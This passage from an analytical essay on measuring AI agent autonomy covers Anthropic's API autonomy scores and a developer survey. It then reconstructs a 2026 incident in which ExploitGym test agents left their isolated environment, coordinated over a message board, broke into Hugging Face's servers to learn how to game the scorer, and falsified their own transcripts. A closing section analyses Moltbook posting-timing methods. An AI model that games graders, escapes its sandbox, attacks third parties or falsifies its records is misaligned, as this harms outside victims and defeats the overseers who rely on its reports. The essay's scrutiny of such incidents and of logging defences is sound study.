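| Routine checks that a system is running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Anthropic set no fixed criteria for the individual scores and relied on Claude's general judgement. Claude can therefore take unexpected circumstances into account, but a score of 8 has no definite meaning, and Anthropic recommends using the scores only for comparisons.

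Even comparisons between scores can be strange. Routine system checks score as high on autonomy as planting hidden code, presumably because nobody asks for each check. NIST's washing machine might also score high. The score seems to reflect the absence of a human more than the difficulty of the agent's decisions.

Many of the actions may not have been real. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades went through, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. Agents in such tests are often supposed to act alone, so the high-risk, high-autonomy corner of the chart may contain fewer real deployments than it appears to.

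Claude also classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample.

The researchers checked some of these classifications by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it classified a case as having no human involvement, but it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. This can happen when a conversation contains text from people who aren't steering the agent, such as user posts that the agent is moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. If a tenth of the positive classifications were wrong, the 73% would fall to about 66%.

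The figure is an upper bound only on the human involvement that Claude could have seen in the call. Reviews elsewhere, such as a clerk approving refunds in another program, would raise the true figure, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe them. Missing these reviews makes the agents look less supervised than they are, while overestimating involvement within the call has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which error is larger.

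The same doubt applies to the comparison by task complexity. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users. Both explanations are plausible, but if Claude misclassified stray human messages as supervision more often on simple tasks, part of the 20-point gap would be classification error.

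### Counting calls or counting deployments

The API sample consists of calls, so a deployment that makes many calls has more influence on the averages than one that makes few. With eleven deployments, the effect can be dramatic. One of them, a coding agent, makes 1,000 calls, all with an autonomy rating of 3. The other ten make 10 calls each, all with a rating of 8. The average per call is

(1,000 × 3 + 100 × 8) / 1,100 ≈ 3.5,

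and the average per deployment is

(1 × 3 + 10 × 8) / 11 ≈ 7.5.

Someone who saw only the first number would think that these agents mostly followed instructions, although ten of the eleven operated quite independently.

Percentages have the same problem. If a human supervises only the coding agent, 91% of the calls have human involvement but only 9% of the deployments do. If the coding agent is the only one that runs unsupervised, the two figures swap. The share of supervised deployments could therefore be much higher or much lower than Anthropic's 73%.

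The problem affects this sample because software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and Anthropic notes that coding agents tend to make many calls in a row. The better average depends on the question. To estimate how many irreversible actions agents take in a day, one should count calls. A regulator who wants to know how many businesses leave their agents unattended would need to count deployments. Averaging by customer first might be a reasonable compromise, although one customer can run many different agents. Anthropic evidently has some information about which customer made each call, since it leaves out clusters with too few customers.

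### Asking the developers

Surveys usually count each deployment once. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, focused on the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use, and interviewed 20 development teams.

Of the 60 people who answered a question about how many steps their agent takes before a human intervenes, 68% said at most ten, and 47% said fewer than five. The interviews suggest that developers chose such limits because they didn't trust the agents to be reliable over longer runs. In 16 of the 20 cases, the team had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore without constraints, and that team confined the agent to an isolated environment. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, and most of these developers had evidently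 decided to give their agents little autonomy.

The survey's ten steps and the ten actions per prompt in Claude Code describe different things. The survey mostly reflects how developers designed their systems, whereas Anthropic counted what its agent did. Respondents also decided for themselves what a "step" was. One might count every tool call, while another might count "check the customer's insurance" as a single step even if it took fifteen calls.

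The sample is also small. With 60 randomly selected systems, the 95% confidence interval around 68% would run from about 56% to 80%. The selection wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through their own networks and events. The answers also date from 2025, before several generations of more capable models. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The interviews are more useful as evidence of why developers limit their agents, which logs can't show.

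### Whether models could handle more autonomy

Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, users could safely require fewer approvals and assign longer tasks.

Part of the argument rests on the 99.9th percentile, which rose smoothly from October to January. Anthropic reasons that if better models were the only cause, the line should have jumped at each new release. The smooth rise suggests that users were gradually giving longer tasks to models that could already have done them. However, the chart shows a seven-day average, and users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, so better models could also produce a fairly smooth line. Jellyfish Research did find a jump in its own data, where the longest turns held steady at around 70 to 100 minutes with one Claude model, spiked above 150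 minutes during early adoption of the next, and then settled near 90.

Anthropic also mentions METR's time horizon, but says it isn't directly comparable to the length of Claude Code turns. The horizon was nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while the longest turns lasted about 42 minutes. An agent might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes, so there may be no gap. The horizon is also set at a 50% success rate. With the illustrative steepness of 0.6 used earlier, a model with a five-hour horizon would reach 95% success only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes. A user who gives such a model only short tasks may be judging its reliability correctly.

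Anthropic's internal data are better evidence because they include success rates. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged both the difficulty and the success, and Anthropic's employees are not typical users. The models also improved over those months, so the figures may show that autonomy kept pace with capability, with no overhang. Sessions could also have become shorter or easier on average, which would reduce interventions. Li and Nakahara ran into this problem in their simulation, where some blocks of data contained fewer failures to explain than others. They could attribute the fall in interventions to learning only after they added a comparison condition in which the agent didn't learn from earlier corrections.

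Other evidence gives reason to doubt that agents are already handling their current freedom well. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions by who wrote the code that the developer saved to the project. When the agent had written more than 99% of the code, an automatic checker found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when agent and human had both contributed and 0.12 when the human had written everything. The fully agent-written code also cost about three times as much per line as code written by both. These comparisons don't prove that autonomy caused the extra vulnerabilities, because people may delegate some kinds of projects more fully than others.

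The later move to auto mode provides a more direct comparison. Anthropic says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and that adopters on its business plans produced about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. These results support removing most manual approvals, but not quite leaving the model unsupervised, because auto mode replaces the human check with an automatic one. Manual review is also not a very demanding baseline when users approve 97% of prompts. The adopters may also have been more productive developers to begin with. Anthropic could remove that doubt by assigning auto mode to users at random and comparing how much of their code survived review and how much damage the agents did.

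## The Hugging Face incident: reconstructing agents' behaviour from their records

Nobody outside Anthropic could check the logs behind its study, but OpenAI let three outsiders read some of its logs in the summer of 2026, after a serious incident. In July it had been testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment, but many of them exchanged messages, reached the open internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until a week later, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

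OpenAI had set the goal and built the environment, but the agents tried to get a passing score by forbidden means and left the environment. They exercised much more autonomy than OpenAI had granted. Investigators relied mostly on the agents' own records to find out what the agents had done and why.

### Six days with the records

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the outside account of the incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and interviewed nine of its researchers. Their main sources were more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

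OpenAI initially gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators traced messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that the set lacked transcripts for most of those agents. A check by OpenAI suggested that the set covered only about 30% of the activity. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set.

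Wijk and colleagues checked this larger dataset against 100 randomly chosen messages. They found the likely writer of 99 and the exact action that sent 93. They conclude that agents in the dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample supports this fairly well, although with one miss in 100, the true missing share could statistically be as high as about 4.7%.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to check a clock. To test the method, they hid known times and estimated them from the neighbouring ones. The median error was about 12 seconds, but a few estimates were off by hours. The estimates are accurate enough to show when hundreds of agents changed course, but not always which of two agents acted first.

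Three people couldn't read all the records in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). They delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They describe these analysis agents as often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. When one of the attackers submitted malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, the analysis agent's summary didn't make the deception clear.

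GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents ran on it, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls HPIM. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but couldn't rule them out. A second analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check, because that model would have been less likely to share the same biases.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and that about 700 of them, or 58%, had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, but the dataset leaves out those that never found the board. If there were 30,000 in total, for example, only about 2% joined the attack. The 58% is more relevant to how such agents behave once they are in contact with each other, while the share of all agents launched is more relevant to how often a test run ends in an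 attack.

### Inferring the motive

Early accounts, such as The Decoder's pre-investigation article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said the agents' goal was to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive was probably to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked so they could trick it. Motive here means the purpose that best explains an agent's actions and written reasoning, whether or not the agent experiences anything like wanting.

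Their explanation starts with impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, and one had confirmed that the method worked. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. They hoped records of other ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show how the scorer made this check.

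METR and Redwood's main argument against the theft explanation, in a statement Forlini quotes, is that the agents could already generate the answers (the flags) when they attacked. This is good evidence because it rests on the order of events and not only on the reasons the agents gave. But a flag is not a full solution, so an agent that expected the scorer to check its method might still have wanted to copy someone else's legitimate solution, especially if its own task was solvable.

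The investigators also had analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every motive they found.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
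| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents had both of the top two tags, so these counts hardly separate the two explanations. The analysis agents also chose a primary motive for each agent. This was learning about the scorer for around 60% and getting solutions or other agents' runs for roughly 30%. That order would be wrong only if they had misassigned more than about 15 agents to the scorer. This is possible, because the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail. They also think the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since a stolen record could contain both a solution and clues about the scorer. Learning about the scorer still seems to have been the leading motive overall, though stealing solutions may have been the main one for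 a sizeable minority.

OpenAI's report includes evidence that doesn't depend on reading the agents' reasoning. According to Forlini, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. This strongly suggests that very hard or impossible tasks led to the behaviour, but the figure is consistent with both explanations, because an agent with an impossible task might look for a solution or for a way around the scorer.

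Molina points out that a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what produces its behaviour, but there are some grounds for trusting it in this case. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, which they would have had reason to leave out if they were writing for an audience. One acknowledged this but carried on, writing "task impossible, peers doing it". A search of all the transcripts found no agent that planned to manipulate its reasoning to fool the scorer. However, the stated reasons were often vague, and many agents had only a general hope of finding something useful.

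The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI hadn't set up any check of their transcripts, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had generated. An observer who knew this but saw only the agents' actions would have struggled to explain why agents with the right answers attacked another company. Behaviour often fits several goals, partly because it also depends on what the agent expects to happen, and in this case the agents' written reasoning showed what they expected.

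A direct test of the motive would be to run the agents again, tell some of them that nobody would check their transcripts, and see whether they still looked for the scorer. The investigators couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated HPIM and barred even its own researchers from accessing it.

### Independent of humans but directed by an agent

No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but some agents gave instructions to others. One agent, which the report calls PHASEONE[big], sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 runs at random and found that 9 had received assignments traceable to this agent. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be from about 17% to 48%.

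If autonomy means acting without human direction, all 30 agents were highly autonomous. Antsaklis, however, counts help from another machine as intervention, which would make the nine less autonomous. Meakin's formula for robots can quantify the difference. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes to its environment and receives 40 assignments from a coordinating agent but no messages from humans. Its score is (200 − 0) / 200 = 1.00 if only humans count as supervisors, and (200 − 40) / 200 = 0.80 if the coordinating agent counts too. The score for the two agents together is 1.00 again, because the assignments are now internal to the system.

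Whether to assess the group or a single agent depends on the question. To find out whether humans were in control, an evaluator should look at the group, and humans clearly weren't in control of it. To predict what one of these agents would do alone, the evaluator has to separate the agent's own decisions from those it received. Testing a single agent may also understate what a group can do. The investigators think the agents reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Part of the reason is that some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others.

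An assignment doesn't prove control. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the motive analysis had a tag for an assignment or a division of labour, so most seem to have joined for other reasons. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Direction from other agents could also restrain an agent. One agent considered emailing a dataset's owner and asked the board for consent, but dropped the idea when another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they treated each other's requests as instructions, but this question was outside the investigators' mandate.

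Group behaviour also makes the statistics harder to interpret. Of 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack, more than 90% joined in. Nearly all were copies of one model and could read the same messages, so their decisions were far from independent. The figure is strong evidence about how HPIM behaved in this situation, but as evidence about how AI agents behave in general, it is closer to one observation than to 533.

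### Transcripts that are false in places

Some agents altered their own transcripts so that a recorded action or result differed from the real one. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The share of individual entries that were false is much smaller, because every case they found was a small and obvious test. The findings about who communicated and who joined the attack therefore probably don't depend on false entries.

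Undetected cases are more worrying. The search for falsified transcripts missed several that the investigators knew about, including one by the agent that had started the message board. If the search caught only half of the cases, the true number would be 192, or about 15%. It was also most likely to miss good falsifications, which matter most. The investigators reply that a falsification that leaves no trace would be far more sophisticated than the crude tests they saw, and that they would have expected to find attempts of intermediate quality. This argument seems reasonable for the week they studied, because the agents shared their methods openly on the board. It is weaker for the days afterwards, when agents gained access to more of OpenAI's systems.

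In the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not humans. This makes it less likely that the agents deliberately tried to mislead the investigation, but a false entry still misleads anyone who relies on it.

The evaluator therefore needs a second record to compare with the transcript. The message board partly served this purpose, because each message should appear both on the board and in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. But when OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents already had administrator access to the system that stored it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but can't rule it out. Hugging Face kept separate records, and The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Those records are more independent because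 neither OpenAI nor its agents' software produced them, although the agents had also been inside Hugging Face's systems.

### Log analysis and independent records of action

Before the incident, researchers were already calling for closer study of agents' records. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should study what an agent received, did and produced, because a pass or fail can overstate or understate what the agent can do. On a test of airline customer service, they found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had caused evaluators to underestimate by nearly 50% how reliably agents performed over five attempts. On ExploitGym, evaluators could have overestimated agents instead, because an agent that submitted a generated flag would have passed without breaking into the target, much as cheating can inflate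 a time horizon.

Kirgis and colleagues also point out that how much proof an analysis needs depends on its purpose. Someone looking for rare, dangerous actions can check each reported case by hand, so the main concern is to avoid missing any. By this standard, a few verified transcripts are enough to show that agents attacked Hugging Face. The claim that about 60% of them acted mainly to understand the scorer is harder to support, because false positives and missed cases both change the percentage. Such figures also depend on how the behaviour is defined. The share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts was at least 20% under a narrow definition and around 50% under a looser one.

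Careful reading can't recover an action that is missing from the transcript. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, address this with a tool that logs system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to another computer. The tool logs calls from the agent and every program the agent starts, and it doesn't use the agent's own account of its actions.

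An agent's transcript and the system record can differ considerably even when nobody has falsified either. In one run, an agent had to find invented references in a bibliography. Its transcript showed a single action that looked up seven titles, while the system record showed 35 connections to a reference database. A script that copied private keys to a stranger's server could likewise appear in the transcript as one successful command.

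Bühler and colleagues tried the tool on 77 tasks with three models, running each task three times. Among the tasks on which all three runs passed the usual tests, the agent did things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the files used for grading in 7%. In a separate security trial, the tool detected four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. These are good results for single agents on short tasks, but the ExploitGym agents worked in large groups, some of them for days.

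A system-level record might have exposed the falsified entries by showing which commands really ran, but it would need protection from the agents. AgentSpy records system calls inside the same virtual machine as the agent, so an agent with full control of that machine could probably interfere with the recording. The investigators would still have needed the written reasoning, because a connection to Hugging Face looks the same whether the agent wants a solution or information about the scorer.

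### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI chose the period that the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material came from the last week. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

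OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

Critics objected that an investigation on these terms isn't independent. The company under investigation decided what was in scope, could edit the result and can refuse access next time. The terms also fell short of METR's own standard. According to The Decoder, METR had said shortly before that investigators should be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR got the interviews and, eventually, most of the transcripts. It could use GPT-5.6 Sol but not HPIM,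 and it had no access to the training data.

METR replies in the report itself, where Wijk and colleagues say they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They are candid about this influence but don't say which decisions would have been different without it. They still stand by their conclusions on the seven questions, and note that they took no payment apart from the computing credits.

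The terms weaken any claim about how common such behaviour is or where it came from more than they weaken the account of what happened between 7 and 13 July. Even for that week, the findings depended heavily on how much OpenAI chose to share. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit, and the investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified some of the transcripts.

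## Moltbook: telling agents from their human operators by timing

Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Its makers reserve posting for agents, many of which run on OpenClaw, but an agent's owner can leave it alone, tell it what to post, or post under its name. Researchers who study Moltbook see only posts, comments, timestamps and account profiles, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read the agents' written reasoning.

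Within days, accounts on Moltbook were claiming to be conscious, founding a religion called Crustafarianism, discussing secret languages and publishing manifestos against humanity. Some observers saw the beginnings of a machine society. Fortune (2026) quoted the more sceptical view that the excitement revealed more about people than about the bots. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* attributed one early episode mostly to excessive loyalty to a user, "maybe with a side of direct human puppeteering".

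Humans could certainly have directed the agents' posts. The security company Wiz found that anyone could read Moltbook's database, which contained access keys for about 1.5 million agents. About 17,000 human accounts operated them, an average of roughly 88 each. The dispute is about how autonomously the agents wrote particular posts.

### Regular posting as a sign of autonomy

Ning Li tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting on their own from agents prompted by their owners. OpenClaw wakes each agent on a schedule called a heartbeat. The agent reads the site, decides whether to post, and waits for the next heartbeat. Li reports that Moltbook's instructions set a minimum of four hours between visits. An owner can prompt the agent at any time, so Li reasoned that agents left alone would post at regular intervals and that human prompting would make the intervals irregular.

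The measure is the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an author's posts:

*CV* = *σ* / *μ*,

where *μ* is the mean gap and *σ* is the standard deviation of the gaps. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and so does one that posts exactly every thirty minutes. If posts arrive at random but at a constant average rate, the coefficient is 1 over the long run. A value above 1 therefore means that the posts are more bunched together than random timing would make them.

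Li collected 226,938 posts from 55,932 authors over fourteen days and classified the 9,838 authors who had posted at least five times.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's classification | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

The other 82% of authors posted too rarely to classify. Li left comments out of the calculation because agents can reply immediately when another account mentions them, and those replies would make even an agent that no human was prompting look irregular.

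### The first posts of six viral phenomena

For each of six phenomena that had attracted attention outside the site, Li then looked for the earliest post or comment containing related keywords and checked the timing of its author's activity.

| Phenomenon | Timing of the first author |
|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular (above 1) |
| Crustafarianism | Very irregular (above 2) |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Very irregular (above 2) |
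| Hostility to humans | Unclear (0.88) |
| Talk of "my human" | Too few posts |
| Secret languages | Too few posts |

In the abstract, Li counts four phenomena from irregular accounts, but the detailed results contain only these three. None of the six came from an account with clearly regular timing, and Li concluded that the most striking posts were probably human performances. Li attributes the phrase "my human" to the platform, because Moltbook's instruction file suggested that agents post about how they had helped their human.

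The absence of regular authors from this list is weak evidence, because only four of the first authors had posted enough to classify. If 15.3% of classifiable authors are regular, the probability that four picked at random include no regular authors is 0.847⁴, or about 51%. An earlier version of Li's study put the regular share at 26.5%, which gives about 29%. Either way, the result could easily have occurred by chance if timing had nothing to do with who started the phenomena.

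The first author to use a keyword may also have had little influence on later posts that used it. For example, the keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", which can appear in many kinds of post.

Li's attribution of the first consciousness post looks doubtful for another reason. Li describes the post as a discussion of error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and considers it consistent with careful human composition. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, mentions a post called "Error Correction is Everywhere" by an agent named Dominus, probably the same one. On the night that post appeared, Dominus submitted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous comment. No person types that fast, so software was submitting at least some of the account's text, though the owner could still have suggested the topic.

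### One missed prompt and one long gap

The coefficient describes an account as a whole, so it can miss a single human intervention. Suppose an agent posts every four hours, and its owner prompts one extra post half an hour after a scheduled one. The gaps are 4, 4, 0.5, 3.5, 4 and 4 hours. Their mean is 3.33 hours and their standard deviation is 1.28 hours, so the coefficient is about 0.38 and the agent counts as autonomous. If the extra post is the one that goes viral, the method wrongly treats the account's most widely seen post as autonomous.

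The owner can intervene much more often without reaching the human-influenced category. If the owner prompts an extra post half an hour after every scheduled one, the gaps alternate between 0.5 and 3.5 hours. Their mean is 2 hours and their standard deviation is 1.5 hours, so the coefficient of variation is 0.75. The account is classified as unclear, even though the owner prompted half of its posts.

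The opposite error can occur without any human intervention. An agent that posts every four hours but once goes silent for two days might have gaps of 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 48 hours. The mean is 11.3 hours and the standard deviation is 16.4 hours, so the coefficient of variation is about 1.45. Li's method would classify this agent as human-influenced even if the silence occurred only because its owner's laptop was off or Moltbook was down.

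Moltbook did go offline during the study, for about 44 hours by Li's account. Li describes removing gaps of less than one second, which could be duplicate submissions, but doesn't mention removing gaps that spanned the shutdown. If they stayed in, the effect is severe. For an agent with *k* gaps of 4 hours and one of 48, the coefficient is

*CV* = 44√*k* / (4*k* + 48).

This stays above 1 until *k* reaches 96, given at least four gaps in total, which Li's five-post minimum requires. Ninety-six four-hour gaps take sixteen days, but the study covered only fourteen. So an agent that kept perfectly to a four-hour schedule before and after the shutdown would still have been classified as human-influenced.

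The shutdown can't account for all the irregularity. Li also recalculated the share of autonomous authors over different stretches of the data, and it ranged from 9.2% to 47.9%, with the lowest value before the shutdown. Li explains that a longer stretch reveals more irregularity in each author, while many new authors with short, regular records push the share up. Both explanations are sensible, but they mean the 15.3% depends heavily on when the study started and stopped.

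### Checks against content and ownership

Li had no set of posts known to be prompted or unprompted, and so looked for indirect support. A language model rated each post for features such as promotion, vagueness and exaggerated talk of being an AI, and Li combined the ratings into a score for human influence. Li also examined the X accounts of the agents' owners. An owner with no followers, for example, might have created the account only for Moltbook.

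Neither signal was clearly associated with timing. The *P* value, the probability of seeing an association at least as strong by chance if there were none, was 0.20 for content and 0.42 for ownership. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05. Li concludes that the three signals measure independent aspects of human involvement, but the results could equally mean that at least one of them doesn't measure human involvement at all.

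The critic has the better case here. If owners who prompt their agents often do so to advertise something, irregular accounts should contain more advertising, and Li expected something like this at first. The study's discussion still cites an earlier finding that the share of owners with no followers rose from 18.3% among the most regular authors to 28.5% among the most irregular, and calls the agreement between signals strong evidence. If agreement on advertising would have supported the method, the lack of it should count somewhat against the method.

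The content score doesn't refute the timing method, because the score itself may be wrong. Li counts exaggerated talk of being an AI as a sign of a human author. Propensity Labs' *Humans on Moltbook*, which tried to identify human authors by their writing style, treats AI jargon and posts about being an AI as signs of an AI author. Both interpretations are plausible, since a person impersonating an agent would probably exaggerate, and an agent told to be itself might write mostly about being an AI.

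Propensity Labs examined the 1,000 most popular posts and judged about two-thirds of them likely human. A language model's assessment of the style made up 70% of each judgement, and simple statistics such as variation in sentence length made up the rest. This result seems to support Li, but the two methods measure different things. If an owner tells an agent to write a manifesto and the agent writes every word, a perfect style test would detect an AI, while a perfect timing test would detect a human. Propensity Labs acknowledges that people could have posted AI-generated text and that owners could have given their agents very specific prompts.

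### The shutdown as an experiment

Li's main validation uses the shutdown. When Moltbook came back, it had reset every agent's login, so owners had to restore access by hand. Li expected agents to return first if their owners were actively prompting them. Of the agents that returned early, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of authors overall.

The 36.9% seems inconsistent with the 54.8% in the main results, but it matches the earlier version of the study. That version covered ten days and required only three posts per author, and 2,877 of its 7,807 classifiable authors had a coefficient above 1. The final version has a longer period, in which more interruptions can occur, and a minimum of five posts. The minimum affects the result because an author with three posts has only two gaps, *a* and *b*. With the standard deviation calculated as in the examples above, the coefficient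 for two gaps is

*CV* = |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*),

which can't exceed 1 however irregular the author is. Including these authors therefore lowers the irregular share. Early returners are 2.4 times as likely to be irregular as the authors in the earlier version, and 1.6 times as likely as those in the final one. The second comparison probably mixes two sets of rules, since the share among early returners may also have changed.

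A more serious problem is that early returners, by definition, posted both before and after the shutdown, so their records contain a very long gap unless Li removed it. The formula for *k* gaps shows that this gap alone is enough to push a perfectly regular agent above 1. Authors who posted only before the shutdown or only after it have no such gap, so they lower the overall share. Most early returners might have looked irregular even if nobody had ever prompted them. A fairer test would compare early returners with late ones, using only gaps from before the shutdown.

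Even a fair test would mainly measure how attentive the owners were, because every agent needed a human to log it in again, including agents that had posted without any prompting. An owner who never tells an agent what to write might still restore its access within minutes, while an owner who writes every post might be on holiday and log in late. Owners who prompted their agents were probably somewhat quicker to log them in, so the result mildly supports Li, but it can't separate agents that needed instructions from agents that only needed to be logged in again.

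The same objection applies to Li's inferences from the content. Hostility to humans fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.14% afterward, which Li takes as evidence that people had been promoting it. But the logins interrupted agents of every kind. Talk of "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 7.0%, which Li attributes instead to a temporary disruption of the platform's suggestions. The method offers no independent way to decide which explanation fits which decline.

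The dates of the shutdown are uncertain too. Li puts it between 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, which is nearly 68 hours, not 44. A restart on 2 February would fit the 44-hour figure. However, Lewis quotes posts from 1 February, and Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February. Li's own data include 101 comments from four accounts on 2 February. The site was apparently working during part of the period Li gives for the shutdown, so it isn't clear who returned early. Li wrote the study in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

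### Irregular agents and regular scripts

Zerhoudi and colleagues followed Moltbook for forty days and calculated the same coefficient for the 100 most active agents that were still posting or commenting at the end. Of these, 99 scored above 0.7, the threshold for counting an agent as irregular. The typical gap between an agent's actions was under four minutes, and the most active agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that these were automated accounts working in bursts, whereas by Li's reasoning the irregularity would suggest heavy human involvement.

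Posting in bursts makes an agent's timing irregular even when it runs on a perfect schedule. Suppose an agent wakes every thirty minutes and writes five comments, one second apart. Its timing repeatedly shows four gaps of 1 second followed by one of 1,796 seconds. The mean gap is 360 seconds, the standard deviation is 718 seconds and the coefficient of variation is about 2.0, although no human has intervened.

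This shows that a high coefficient isn't enough to establish human involvement, and that the measure depends on which actions the researcher counts. It doesn't directly refute Li, because Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments, which Li deliberately left out. The busiest accounts are also unlikely to be typical.

Leaving out comments doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent that wakes on schedule can decide not to post. If it posts at each heartbeat with probability *p*, independently of what it did before, the coefficient over a long record is

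*CV* = √(1 − *p*).

An agent has to post at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats to score below 0.5. If it posts at half of them, it scores about 0.71 and counts as unclear. An agent that is selective about when it posts therefore looks less autonomous than one that posts every time, even though selectivity is arguably a sign of more autonomy.

The heartbeat may also not have been four hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a thirty-minute cycle, both as OpenClaw's default and in Moltbook's instructions. An agent on that cycle that posts every four hours on average uses one heartbeat in eight and would score about 0.94, close enough to the cut-off that chance could push it over. The two accounts may describe different versions of the instructions, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes to Moltbook's instruction files in forty days. A change of schedule would itself make the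 agent's posting less regular. An agent that posted every four hours for a week and then every thirty minutes for a week would score about 1.24.

Lewis notes that an agent may also act off schedule because another account mentions it, an outside event triggers it, a busy server makes it retry, or its owner runs out of credit with the company that supplies the model. Lewis accepts that regular timing is good evidence of automation across a large group of accounts, but argues that irregular timing doesn't prove human authorship. The worked examples support this. Li's 54.8% is better read as the share of authors whose timing doesn't show they were autonomous.

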